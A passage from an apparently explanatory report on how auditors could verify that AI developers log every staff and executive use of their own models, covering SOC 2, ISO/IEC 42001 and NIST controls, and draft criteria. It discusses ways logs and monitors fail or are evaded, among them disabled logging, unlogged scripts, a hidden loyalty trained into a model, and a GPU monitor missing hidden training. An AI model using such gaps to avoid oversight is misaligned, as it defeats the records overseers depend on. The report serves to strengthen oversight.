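Having two opinions would make the company more willing to try the addition, because problems with the usage log in the first year need not affect the opinion that its customers ask for. It would also make it easy for the company to drop internal use the following year, since its SOC 2 report would then look like any other. A board that wanted the examination to continue would have to require it separately.

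Promises to customers could also make it harder to keep staff records. Schellman links the confidentiality category to rules on retaining and disposing of sensitive information. A developer that has promised to delete customers' prompts after 30 days would have to separate staff sessions from customers' sessions before it could keep the staff sessions for two years.

A SOC 2+ suits a developer whose staff mostly use the same models as customers, through the same systems. If the main concern is unreleased models, a separate examination is clearer, because customers reading a SOC 2 report do not expect it to cover a research cluster. A separate examination would also keep the result apart from the doubts about "fast and easy" SOC reports discussed in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*. The same auditor could do both and use the SOC 2 tests of the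 login system and change approvals as evidence in the separate examination.

### Existing add-ons

Most companies that buy a SOC 2+ add an existing framework instead of writing their own criteria. Crowe lists common choices from health care, security and cloud computing, and notes that adding a framework produces an opinion on the controls, not the framework's own certificate. The table compares two of these frameworks with three written for AI.

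| Add-on | What it adds on records | Reach over staff use of models |
|---|---|---|
| HITRUST CSF, a security framework popular in health care | Content and retention of audit logs | Little; the logs mainly record security events |
| Cloud Controls Matrix | Protection of logs | Little, for the same reason |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Controls on responsible use of AI, among others | Some, if the description includes internal tools |
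| AI Controls Matrix | Policies on audit logging where the company builds its models | Some, though the policies need not cover each session |
| AIUC-1 | Logs of inputs, outputs and other details, with retention and access controls | Good for the AI agent examined, none for other access paths |

Schellman describes how an auditor can test the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 within Section 4 of a SOC 2 report, as an option for companies that lack the resources for certification. These controls address subjects that the SOC 2 categories do not fully cover, such as safety and responsible use. Adding them does not change which systems the report covers, so a developer that left its research cluster out of the system description would gain no assurance about it.

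The AI Controls Matrix comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that also publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, and has separate audit guidance for companies that build models. That guidance, *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, tells auditors to check for policies on matters such as audit logging in cloud machine-learning pipelines, the systems in which developers train and prepare models. This is closer to researchers' work than most SOC 2 add-ons are. But the instruction is part of a control on audit policies, and an auditor could follow it without comparing any session with the log. STAR for AI, the Alliance's assurance program for AI, gives companies a public place to show that they have undergone an assessment, but a reader would still have to find out whether the assessment included internal models.

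AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The Cloud Security Alliance describes it as a certification standard meant to encourage businesses to adopt agents. According to a copy on myctrl.tools, a third-party site, its logging requirement covers inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, which are nearly the same as the contents of a usage record. It also requires that the records be stored with suitable retention periods and access controls.

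The evidence it suggests is weaker. An auditor might accept a screenshot of the logging configuration, or example log entries showing times, inputs, outputs and user actions. Such evidence shows that logging was on at the time, but it cannot show that the log contains every session or that logging stayed on.

AIUC-1 also applies to particular agents. KPMG obtained certification for its own agentic system, which suggests that a developer could do the same for an internal coding agent. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that assurance for high-risk uses of AI end in a conclusion about the specific deployment. Such a conclusion could be useful for one internal agent, but it would not cover a researcher who loaded model weights on another machine.

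In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Business customers mostly worry that an agent will leak their data or act without permission, so the certification will probably not cover a developer's executives using an unreleased model. It is still in a pilot, with a full launch due in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, argues that the value of an AIUC-1 certificate will depend on how its structure, governance and market acceptance hold up.

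Two documents may be better sources of criteria for staff use, though neither is a ready-made SOC 2 add-on. In February, COSO (2026) published guidance on controls over an organization's own use of generative AI. COSO's internal control framework provides much of the structure of the Trust Services Criteria. The guidance sorts uses into eight types and gives minimum expectations for controls and templates for testing them. Its examples are mostly business tasks such as reconciling accounts, so a developer would have to add the risk that an employee deliberately misuses a capable model. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* summarizes a draft international standard on AI system logging, which covers secure storage, third-party access, log quality and the balance between detailed logs and privacy.

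### The criteria proposed in October and November 2026

The AICPA is revising the Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the October draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements on subjects the AICPA thinks need more attention. New points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and risks from automated decisions.

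Umesh's list does not include logging or employees' use of models. An auditor might discuss staff use under AI governance, and model monitoring could produce some of the same data, but both would be points of focus. Unless the AICPA changes how points of focus work, a company could meet the criterion without a control that addresses them. A requirement to log staff use would need to be in a criterion itself.

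The revision could also limit use of the criteria outside SOC 2. KPMG expects the AICPA to move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and for SOC 3, a shorter report for the general public. That would probably make SOC 2 reports easier to read, but a developer that wanted to apply the same criteria to its whole organization, including research, might have to use the older version or criteria from elsewhere.

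In November the AICPA also proposed an update to the description criteria, the rules for what management must include when it describes its system. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) presents them as criteria for describing a service organization's information system, so they still appear to focus on services to customers. Public summaries of the proposal don't mention a new rule on AI or logging. Requiring management to state whether the description excludes systems on which staff use unreleased models would be a small change, but it could help a great deal because customers would at least know about the gap.

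The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group will accept comments on the new Trust Services Criteria until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, with early adoption allowed. A developer that wants usage records in its 2027 report will therefore probably use the current criteria and write its own additional criteria for those records.

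## What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can verify

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which several AI companies already hold, confirms only that a company has a working AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it governs its AI. It does not give the same assurance as an attestation engagement on the company's records of how staff use its models. If an auditor finds that a developer has a logging policy, a manager responsible for it and log entries from March, the auditor has good evidence that the developer runs a logging process. The auditor does not have to check whether any sessions from March are missing.

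### Scope, risk assessment and internal audit

The developer decides what the certificate covers. Under clause 4.3, it sets and documents the boundaries of its management system after considering its own circumstances and the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), a national edition identical to the international text, allows the "organization" to be one part of a larger company. "Top management", the people who must lead and review the system, then means those who direct that part. A developer could therefore certify only its product division, and its chief executive might have no duties under the system.

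Clause 4.1 requires the developer to determine its roles. A note to the clause distinguishes AI producers, who build, test and deploy systems, from AI providers, who supply products and services, and AI customers, who include users. A frontier developer whose staff use its own models has all three roles. If the scope of its management system names only the producer and provider roles, an executive's private sessions may fall outside that scope.

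Clause 6.1.2 requires the company's risk assessment to identify risks that bear on its AI objectives, so a company whose objectives all concern customers could leave out misuse by insiders. Clause 6.1.4 makes that omission harder to defend because it also requires the company to assess how "foreseeable misuse" of its AI systems could affect people and societies. If a model were very good at hacking, an auditor could reasonably ask why the assessment left out misuse by employees with access to it.

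Under clause 6.1.3, the company chooses controls to treat its risks and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls. Readers can learn more from this statement than from the certificate about whether the management system covers logging of staff use.

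Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, against both the standard and the company's own requirements. If the company's rules require it to log executives' sessions, its internal auditors should check whether it does. The company must choose auditors and run audits so as to ensure objectivity and impartiality. But the results go to "relevant managers", and under clause 9.3 top management reviews the whole AI management system. Neither clause requires a report to the board, so an internal auditor who found that the chief executive was exempt from logging might have to report it to one of the chief executive's subordinates.

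### The controls on logs, monitoring and responsible use

| Annex A control | What a developer that adopts it must do | What it can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Define and document what ongoing operation needs, including monitoring of the system and its performance | Monitoring of the people who use the system |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Decide at which stages of the system's life to keep event logs, at a minimum when the system is in use | The user's name, the prompt and the full output |
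| A.9.2, processes for responsible use | Define and document processes for using AI responsibly | Any check of individual sessions |
| A.9.3, objectives for responsible use | Identify and document objectives | An objective about logging or review |
| A.9.4, intended use | Ensure that people use the system as its documentation intends | A record of each use |

A company does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. Annex B gives guidance on each control, and a company does not have to justify ignoring that guidance.

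The guidance on event logs comes closest to describing a usage record. Its examples of what to log are the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. For a chat tool, that data would include the prompts, so a developer that logged all of this would have much of a usage record, though not the user's name. Another developer might log little besides errors and argue that it had also met the control. The phrase "in use" is also ambiguous. Researchers trying out an unreleased model might say that they are testing it, even on days when they also ask it to write their code.

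The rules on retention and review are loose too. Companies should keep event logs for as long as the system's intended use requires and within their own retention policies, so a 30-day policy could be enough. Separate guidance on technical documentation suggests writing down how staff prioritize and review logs, but it mainly concerns system failures.

Controls A.9.4 and A.3.3 could also help. The guidance on A.9.4 recommends keeping logs or other documents that can show the system is being used as intended, and an auditor could ask for those covering staff use. A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance calls for protection from reprisals. An engineer whose boss told them to switch off logging for an executive could use that process to report it.

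### The audit, from first review to recertification

The rules for certifying a company to ISO/IEC 42001 are in two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of all kinds, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI management systems.

In stage 1, the auditor reviews the company's documents to judge whether it is ready for the main audit. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the documents a company typically keeps, including the scope, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability, event logs and internal audit reports. Stage 1 is the best time to notice a scope that covers the public chatbot but not the research cluster. The auditor can question a misleading scope, but a company may legitimately choose a narrow one.

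In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. For the logging control, the auditor might interview the engineer in charge, look at the settings of two systems and ask to see entries from a few dates. If the auditor finds a major nonconformity, meaning a serious failure to meet a requirement, the company must correct it before it can get a certificate. People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

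A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year, which covers only part of the management system but always checks internal audits, management reviews and the correction of earlier problems. Before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers the whole system. Between these visits, the certification body can carry out a special audit, for example after a complaint, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

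ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to make auditors more competent and independent. Its final draft bars certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security or data protection, or on risk management (ISO, 2025). They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". Members of an audit team must between them know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. These rules would help with an audit of usage records, since an auditor should not check a logging system that a colleague designed.

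The standard also sets rules for audit time, which an annex to the draft bases on how many people under the company's control take part in "AI life cycle processes". If the count covers only those who build and run models, the auditor gets no extra time for the hundreds of other employees who use them.

### A valid certificate with executives' use unrecorded

Suppose a developer's certificate covers "the development and provision of AI products for customers". The company logs every customer session, reviews failures each week and carries out its internal audits on time. Its chief executive and five colleagues use an unreleased model through a separate tool with logging turned off. The certification auditor checks samples from the customer products, finds them in order and recommends the certificate. The auditor has made no mistake and nobody has lied, but the company has no record of how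 those six people used the model.

A wider scope might not solve the problem. Under the guidance in Annex B, an AI policy should include a process for handling exceptions, so a company could document an exemption for its executives and still conform.

To include this use, the developer could change its scope to "the development, provision and internal use of all our models, released or not, by employees, executives, contractors and the agents they start". It would name its role as a user alongside those of producer and provider, and include deliberate misuse by someone with authorized access in its risk assessment. In its statement of applicability, it would adopt A.6.2.8 for every stage at which a model can return output. It would also add its own controls there, such as requiring every entry to name the user, barring people from turning off logging for their own accounts, and having someone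 outside the user's team review a sample.

The standard allows such additions, and clause 6.1.3 requires them where the company's risk assessment shows that the Annex A controls are not enough. iTeh Standards' summary of the draft standard on AI system logging describes what log entries should contain and which events should trigger them. But its examples of triggers include software errors and outliers, so the company would have to add its own trigger for the start of every session.

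Once the company has adopted these controls, it must monitor whether they work and audit itself against them. If a certification auditor found an executive's account with logging turned off, that would be a nonconformity, and the company would have to look for the cause and for similar cases. But the auditor would work from a sample and would not have to compare the log with an independent trace of model use. Even with a good scope and strong controls, certification provides no conclusion about whether the log is complete.

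### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on January 13, 2025, and named the issuer as Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the US. The announcement mentions policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems but doesn't quote the scope, and it refers readers to the certificate on the company's trust site. An Anthropic help article lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products. The certificate also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), dated October 21, 2025. On the usual cycle, the company will need recertification by about January 2028. Anthropic was already certified when its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, but its public statements don't establish whether the certificate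 covered that use.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, an undated page, describes a management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models" and names two roles for the company, AI producer and AI provider. The page displays an ISO 42001 badge but gives no issuer or date. "Models" might include unreleased ones, but the page does not list the role of AI user. The producer role could cover a researcher testing a new model, but probably not an executive asking the same model for help with a private plan. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, lists the products covered by each of several audit programs, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of those programs.

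The think tank CEPA also lists Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Google Cloud is Google's cloud business, so its certificate is weak evidence about Google DeepMind's researchers. CEPA's list doesn't include Meta or xAI, but it may be incomplete.

Some certificates are explicitly for particular products. On March 25, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Oracle, which is not a frontier developer, has certificates from Schellman for several separate management systems, including one for its cloud AI services and another for its health services. An AI developer could set up a separate management system for its staff's use of its own models and have it certified, which would make the certificate's scope clear.

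IBM obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman for Granite, its family of AI models, in under three months with no nonconformities. This may be a sign of mature governance, as IBM says, but it also shows that certification can take less time than the six months an examination of logging controls would typically need to cover.

### A certificate compared with an examination report

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Examination report on usage records |
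|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The management system conforms to the standard | The records or controls meet the stated criteria |
| Period | Normally valid for three years, with yearly surveillance | A stated date or past period |
| What outsiders read | The scope, the issuer and the dates | The auditor's opinion and, in an assertion-based examination, management's assertion |
| Tests and results | In the certification body's report to the company | In the report itself, if the developer asks for them |
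| Problems found | Usually not public | Serious ones change the opinion |

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and four named categories of criteria. A customer with access can read the auditor's tests and results, but the single sentence on OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 management system mentions no tests. A developer commissioning an examination of its usage records should ask for a description of tests like the one in the SOC 2 report, because examination reports outside SOC 2 don't have to include one.

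An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an attestation report together provide more evidence than either alone when they cover the same internal use. An accountant might report that 40 sessions by six researchers between January and June were never logged. The opinion would warn readers, but the accountant cannot make the company fix the problem. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 would require the company to find the cause, look for similar gaps and check that its correction worked. The certification body could ask for evidence of these steps at the next surveillance audit. The accountant can also benefit from control A.4.5, which requires documentation of the computing resources behind an AI system. Once checked, that documentation is a useful start on an inventory of access paths.

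An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds almost nothing to an attestation examination if it covers only customer products. It also adds little if the accountant accepts it as proof that logging works, or if the certification body accepts the accountant's opinion as such proof, because both reports then rest on the same tests. A developer that can afford only one, and whose readers mainly want to know whether any use went unrecorded, should choose the examination, with criteria written to answer that question.

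## Writing criteria an auditor can test

None of the frameworks that accountants and certification bodies already use requires a complete record of how staff use a developer's models, so a developer would have to write at least some of the criteria itself. If those criteria are weak, a careful auditor could give a favorable opinion on a developer that records only half of its staff's use.

### The tests of suitable criteria

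An accountant may perform an attestation engagement only with reason to believe that suitable criteria exist and that readers can see them. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, which preserves an older AICPA text, lists four attributes that suitable criteria must have. The AICPA's current standards use the same four.

- Relevance: the criteria bear on the subject matter.
- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
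- Measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they leave out no relevant factor that would change the conclusion.

Completeness here describes the criteria, not the log. Criteria that mention only the company's chat tool would be incomplete even if the log contained every session in that tool.

Under the international assurance framework, relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help the report's intended users make decisions, according to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The criterion "All staff complete yearly training on responsible AI use" is easy to measure, but it would not help a director decide whether anyone had used a model in secret.

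Criteria are measurable if competent people who apply them would ordinarily get much the same result. An accountant should refuse an engagement whose criteria are too vague for that, and cannot offer a review instead, because the same test applies at every level of assurance. The standard allows for a range of reasonable results, which is wider for forecasts, for example, than for an investment portfolio's past returns.

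Readers must also be able to see the criteria. The developer can publish them or include them in its assertion, or the auditor can include them in the report. If only certain parties can see the criteria, the auditor must restrict the report to those parties. A developer could safely publish its criteria for usage records while keeping its inventory of access paths confidential, because the criteria need only state what the inventory must cover.

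### Three vague criteria, rewritten

A company policy that "usage is appropriately monitored" is not measurable, because one auditor might accept software that raises an alert when an employee downloads too much data, while another might expect a person to read transcripts. A testable version would be "Each month, a reviewer outside the user's team reads at least 200 randomly chosen sessions and records a decision on each within 30 days." Two auditors with the same review notes would count the same number of late decisions.

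The criterion "The company logs use of its approved AI tools" is incomplete because it leaves out a researcher's script that loads the weights directly. The criterion should define its scope by model rather than by tool: "The company creates a usage record for every use of every frontier model it holds, by any access path."

The criterion "Senior staff may turn off logging where confidentiality requires it" is not objective, because the senior staff whose conduct is being examined decide when it applies. A better criterion is "The company records every session by senior staff and limits who can read the records that contain confidential matters."

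### Criteria from the client or from a recognized body

How an auditor assesses whether criteria are suitable depends on who wrote them. Under AT Section 101, criteria from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated are suitable by definition. Criteria from other groups of experts are ordinarily suitable if the group followed due process, which includes publishing a draft for comment. If the company wrote its own criteria, the auditor has to judge them against the four attributes.

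FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria*, guidance from Canada's accounting and auditing standard setters, adds that some frameworks consist of principles too general to serve as criteria. Anthropic's goal of preventing dangerous use of its models within the company is one such principle, because an auditor could not test it until someone defined "dangerous use" and "preventing".

The company or its client chooses which criteria to use, and quite different criteria can be suitable. In the PCAOB text's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Similarly, one AI developer might choose a criterion on its controls, such as "every staff account has logging switched on", and another a criterion on its records, such as "every staff session appears in the log".

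A developer has an incentive to write criteria that it already meets. It could reduce this problem by publishing a draft and inviting comments from security researchers, other auditors and its own staff. Several developers could also have an expert group write common criteria through due process, which would make it easier for readers to compare the developers. Auditors of web certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, already use specialized criteria.

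### How the AICPA wrote its stablecoin criteria

The AICPA recently took a new subject, stablecoins, through the formal process. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The AICPA's criteria cover tokens that an issuer backs with assets such as cash. Holders want to know whether the issuer has enough assets to redeem their tokens. The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee published a first draft in December 2023. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA seeks comments on criteria for stablecoins*, the draft covered the tokens outstanding and the assets available to redeem them at a specific point in time.

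A subgroup of the committee's digital assets working group, chaired by someone from the accounting firm RSM, developed the criteria. The committee issued the final version on March 6, 2025, after public comment. AICPA (2025) calls it the first framework available for issuers to report on stablecoins.

These criteria did not cover issuers' controls over their operations between reporting dates. On June 12, 2025, the AICPA proposed a second part to cover them, with public comments due by August 11. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA proposes controls framework for stablecoin issuers* lists eight areas the draft covers, including token creation, cryptographic key management, vendors and general IT controls. The Texas Society of CPAs praised the draft's glossary and recommended aligning the criteria with existing audit procedures (TXCPA (2025)). The AICPA (2026) added the finished second part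 on January 12. It contains control objectives and guidance for issuers and accountants on judging whether controls achieve them.

The AICPA finished its stablecoin criteria about 25 months after publishing the first draft. It has since urged officials to use them in rules under the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*. If the AICPA published a first draft of criteria for usage records in early 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would finish in 2029. Any engagement before then would need criteria written by a developer or an industry group.

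Stablecoins are also easier to audit than usage records because some of the evidence comes from outside the issuer. An auditor can usually count the tokens on a public blockchain and ask a bank to confirm a deposit. No outsider keeps a count of a developer's internal sessions, so criteria for usage records should require the developer to keep a separate trace of model use, such as a log of computing jobs.

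### A draft set for internal model use

The best published source of wording is Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Journal of Accountancy lists NIST standards among the benchmarks that accountants may use to report on computer security. The catalog's controls on logs have the prefix AU, for "audit and accountability". FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces all 56 AU controls and enhancements in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, along with its own requirements.

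Many of the controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. AU-11, for example, requires an organization to keep its audit records for a period it chooses. If a developer chose seven days, an auditor could test the criterion, but the log would be nearly useless. FedRAMP fills in some blanks itself, but its wording doesn't always suit usage records. For AU-12, which covers the parts of a system that must generate records, FedRAMP's minimum is all components "where audit capability is deployed/available". That might exclude a research cluster with no logging installed.

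The table below fills in the blanks for internal model use and adds criteria that the AU controls lack. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Draft criterion | Nearest NIST controls |
|---|---|---|
| Models and access paths | The developer keeps a dated inventory of every frontier model it holds, including unreleased and helpful-only versions, and of every access path to each. It adds a new path before anyone uses it. Every use creates a usage record. The developer also keeps separate logs of computing jobs and of each time anyone reads the weights. | AU-2, AU-12 |
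| Identity | Each record names one person. If an agent made the request, the record identifies the agent and the person for whom it was acting, even if another agent started it. | AU-3, AU-10 |
| Contents | Each record gives the time in Coordinated Universal Time, the model and version, the access path, the safety settings, the full prompts and outputs, and the tools the model used. For unreleased and helpful-only models, it also gives the user's stated purpose. | AU-3, AU-8, AU-14 |
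| Protection from alteration | Within an hour, the developer copies each record to a separate system that prevents anyone from changing it, or deleting it before its retention period ends. Any change to a logging setting needs approval from two people, one of them outside the user's reporting line. | AU-9 |
| Logging failure | If an access path stops producing records, the developer blocks it or switches to a backup log within 15 minutes, and documents the gap. | AU-5 |
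| Retention | The developer keeps the full record for two years and everything except the text for six. It keeps both for longer if an investigation or legal claim is open. | AU-11 |
| Review | Each month, the developer selects 200 sessions at random, every session that its software flagged, and one session for each person who used an unreleased or helpful-only model. A reviewer reads these and records a decision on each within 30 days of the end of the month. | AU-6 |
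| Independence of the reviewer | Nobody reviews a session by themselves, their manager or a member of their team. For executives' sessions, independent directors appoint the reviewer, and management cannot dismiss that person. | None |
| Executives | Every criterion applies to executives, directors, contractors and agents as it does to other staff. Nobody can grant an exemption from recording. | None |
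| Escalation | Within five working days, the reviewer reports any unrecorded use, any attempt to disable logging and any session that did not match its stated purpose to a committee of independent directors. | AU-6 |

The row on identity matters more as agents do more of the work. An engineer might start a coding agent that starts 20 others, all running under one service account. A log that named only the service account would not show whose instructions the agents were following. AU-10 covers this case because it requires strong evidence that a person, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action.

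The criteria need to require logs with much more content than an ordinary security log. NIST's discussion of AU-3, in the copy on STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, suggests fields such as time stamps, network addresses, user or process identifiers and file names. A log could have all of these without recording what the user asked. A separate control, AU-14, covers the content of sessions, and none of FedRAMP's baselines includes it. The baselines also leave out NIST's enhancements on write-once storage and on requiring two people to approve a deletion. A cloud service could therefore meet FedRAMP's requirements without three of the features that would help most against an insider.

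The draft criterion requires a developer to block an access path when its logging fails, which may seem harsh, especially if the path serves an expensive research project. The criterion follows NIST's enhancement AU-5(4), under which organizations choose full shutdown, partial shutdown or reduced operation unless another log takes over. A developer can therefore avoid interruptions by paying for a backup log.

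The AU controls do not require the reviewer to be independent of the user. For most staff, a security team in another department is probably independent enough. But every department reports to the chief executive, so the draft assigns the review of executives' sessions to someone who reports to the board's independent directors. This protection is weaker at a company whose chief executive can replace the directors.

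### Full text or a hash of each prompt

A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Any change to the text produces a different code, and the only way to recover the text from the code is to guess the text and check whether the guess produces the same code. A developer could store a hash of each prompt and output instead of the words.

Logging a hash instead of the full text leaves a thief with almost nothing useful. Staff prompts contain research secrets, personal details and, with helpful-only models, perhaps instructions for making weapons, so a full-text log would be one of the most attractive things in the company to steal. NIST also has an enhancement, AU-3(3), that limits the personal information in audit records.

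But a reviewer cannot tell from a hash what someone wrote. If an executive spent a week asking a model how to get around the board, a log of hashes would show a week of sessions but not their subject. The hashes would help an investigator only if someone produced the original text. So the draft set requires full text, the only version that allows a meaningful review.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At about four characters per token (the word fragments that models process), a session of 100,000 tokens takes up roughly 400 kilobytes, so a million such sessions would fit on a single large disk. Theft is a more serious concern. The developer could encrypt the text, let only the reviewers open it and log each time they do. It could also keep a hash of every session in a second system under different administrators, so that any edit to the text would create a mismatch.

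Recording what employees type also raises legal questions that vary by country. NIST's AU-14 calls for organizations to consult legal counsel when developing session recording. A developer with staff in London or Paris would have to do this before finalizing its criteria, because criteria written for California may be unlawful to meet there.

### How long to keep the records

NIST's guidance on AU-11, its control for retaining audit records, is to keep records until the organization no longer needs them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes, according to a copy published by Open Security Architecture. An auditor could not test that guidance as written, because it gives no number for retention and the company would decide how long it needed the records.

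Developers must keep records at least until the auditor finishes the examination. If an auditor examines all of 2027 and finishes in April 2028, the record of a session from January 1, 2027 has to last 16 months. With a one-year retention period, some of the evidence would be deleted before the auditor finished. Two years leaves some margin for a late report or a follow-up question.

Investigators may need records for much longer, because a hidden loyalty that an employee built into a model might come to light only after several years. But each additional year of full text adds to what a thief could take and to what the company may have to hand over in a lawsuit. Keeping the rest of the record for six years is a compromise. It would still show who had used which model and when, though investigators could no longer read the conversation.

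### Legal and personnel matters

Some staff sessions are sensitive for good reasons. A company lawyer might use a model to draft advice on a lawsuit, a personnel manager might use one to prepare a dismissal, and an engineer might ask one how to report a manager for misconduct. Developers will want to exempt at least the first two from the log, but anyone planning misuse could then avoid logging by labeling their sessions "legal".

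A better rule is to record these sessions like any other and restrict who can read the records. The developer could give records of legal sessions to an outside lawyer who reports to the independent directors, and records of personnel sessions to a reviewer outside that department. Access to sessions about reporting misconduct needs similar limits, since engineers may not ask questions they think their manager will see.

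The developer may still withhold some records from the auditor. PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* covers a similar case, in which defense contractors under examination withhold documents to protect attorney-client privilege. The auditor can ordinarily still give assurance if the contractor has reasonable grounds, an executive officer has approved them, the cases are few and there is enough other evidence. An executive's approval is a weak safeguard when the records cover executives' own use of the models, so the criteria should require the independent directors to approve each restriction and the developer to disclose how many records it withheld.

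### Why "the use was legitimate" resists measurement

Most readers of an opinion on usage records would like to know whether staff used the models for proper purposes. However, "all use was legitimate" is not a measurable criterion, because two competent auditors could read the same transcript and disagree. Suppose a chief executive asks an unreleased model which directors are likely to oppose a merger and how to persuade them. This could be ordinary preparation for a meeting or part of a plan to escape the board's control.

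Accountants have faced this problem with defense contractors. Contractors that joined an industry initiative on business ethics fill in a yearly questionnaire about their policies and programs, and an accountant can examine the answers. Under AT Section 9101, the accountant gathers evidence that the policies existed and operated during the period. In the report, the accountant must expressly disclaim any opinion on whether individual employees obeyed the company's code or whether the company complied with procurement law.

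The accountant can still object to an ineffective procedure. In one of the standard's sample reports, a contractor answers that it has an appropriate way of telling employees the outcome of their complaints about misconduct, but it mostly hands out newspaper articles and press releases about violations it has reported to the government. The accountant takes exception to the answer because employees would hear nothing about complaints that the company did not have to report.

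Criteria for usage records can likewise require observable steps toward judging a session. Before using an unreleased or helpful-only model, the user would have to name the project and the person who approved it. The developer would publish a list of specific prohibited acts, such as attacking an outside network without written permission or secretly training a model to favor one person. The reviewer would record each session as matching its stated purpose, not matching it, or unclear. Mismatched and unclear sessions would both go to the independent directors, so that a reviewer could not quietly drop a difficult case.

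The developer could also measure how consistent these decisions are. A second reviewer would judge a tenth of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, and the developer would report how often the two agreed. Frequent disagreement would mean the list of prohibited acts needed clearer wording.

An executive could still write "strategy project" as the purpose and get a friendly colleague to approve it. The criteria can make this harder by barring approval from anyone who reports to the user. But even if every step were in order, the auditor could report only that the company had followed its procedure. The opinion should state, as the defense contractors' reports do, that it does not cover whether each use was proper.

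## Testing whether every use was logged

The draft criteria require a record of every use of every frontier model, and an auditor cannot test that by reading the log. Suppose the auditor checks 500 entries and finds that each one names the right person, model and time. A researcher could still have spent March querying an unreleased model through a script that never wrote to the log, and checking 5,000 entries would not reveal it.

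To test for false entries, accountants start with an entry in the log and look for other evidence that the session took place. They test for missing entries in the opposite direction, starting with evidence from outside the log and looking for the matching entry. Only the second test can find the researcher's script.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this for AI agents. The proof assumes that a company can leave events out of its own records but cannot alter records that others keep. If a person approves every email an agent sends except one, and the agent does not log that one, the company's log is the same as if the email had never been sent. Nobody who reads only that log can therefore conclude that a person approved every email. A single unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim, but supporting it takes an outside record that would have captured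 any such email. Zhao leaves out materiality and sampling. An accountant's opinion allows for immaterial gaps, so it needs somewhat less than the proof requires, but it still needs a source other than the log.

### Listing the access paths

The auditor first checks the developer's inventory of access paths against a second list, built from records the company keeps for other reasons. The storage system shows where each copy of a model's weights is. The permission system shows which people and programs can read those copies or call a model server. Invoices show which outside companies run the developer's models. Engineers may also remember an undocumented temporary tool. Any path missing from the developer's inventory is a deviation, even if it has little traffic.

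A test can fail unnoticed if the list it relies on is incomplete. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns how much current AI chips draw during the kinds of work an operator has declared, and raises an alarm at other work, such as hidden training. In one experiment, the monitor's reference data left out one kind of declared work, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It raised no alarm on the declared work either, so the inspectors had no sign that it had stopped working. The paper notes that this can happen without cheating, because inspectors may fail to record everything the operator declared.

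Next, to confirm that each path writes to the log, the auditor reads the path's settings, sends a request through it and finds the entry. The auditor also checks when logging began. If a research tool opened on February 3 and its earliest entry is from February 20, the log has a gap of 17 days, even if the tool passes every test in April.

### Comparing the log with records that other people keep

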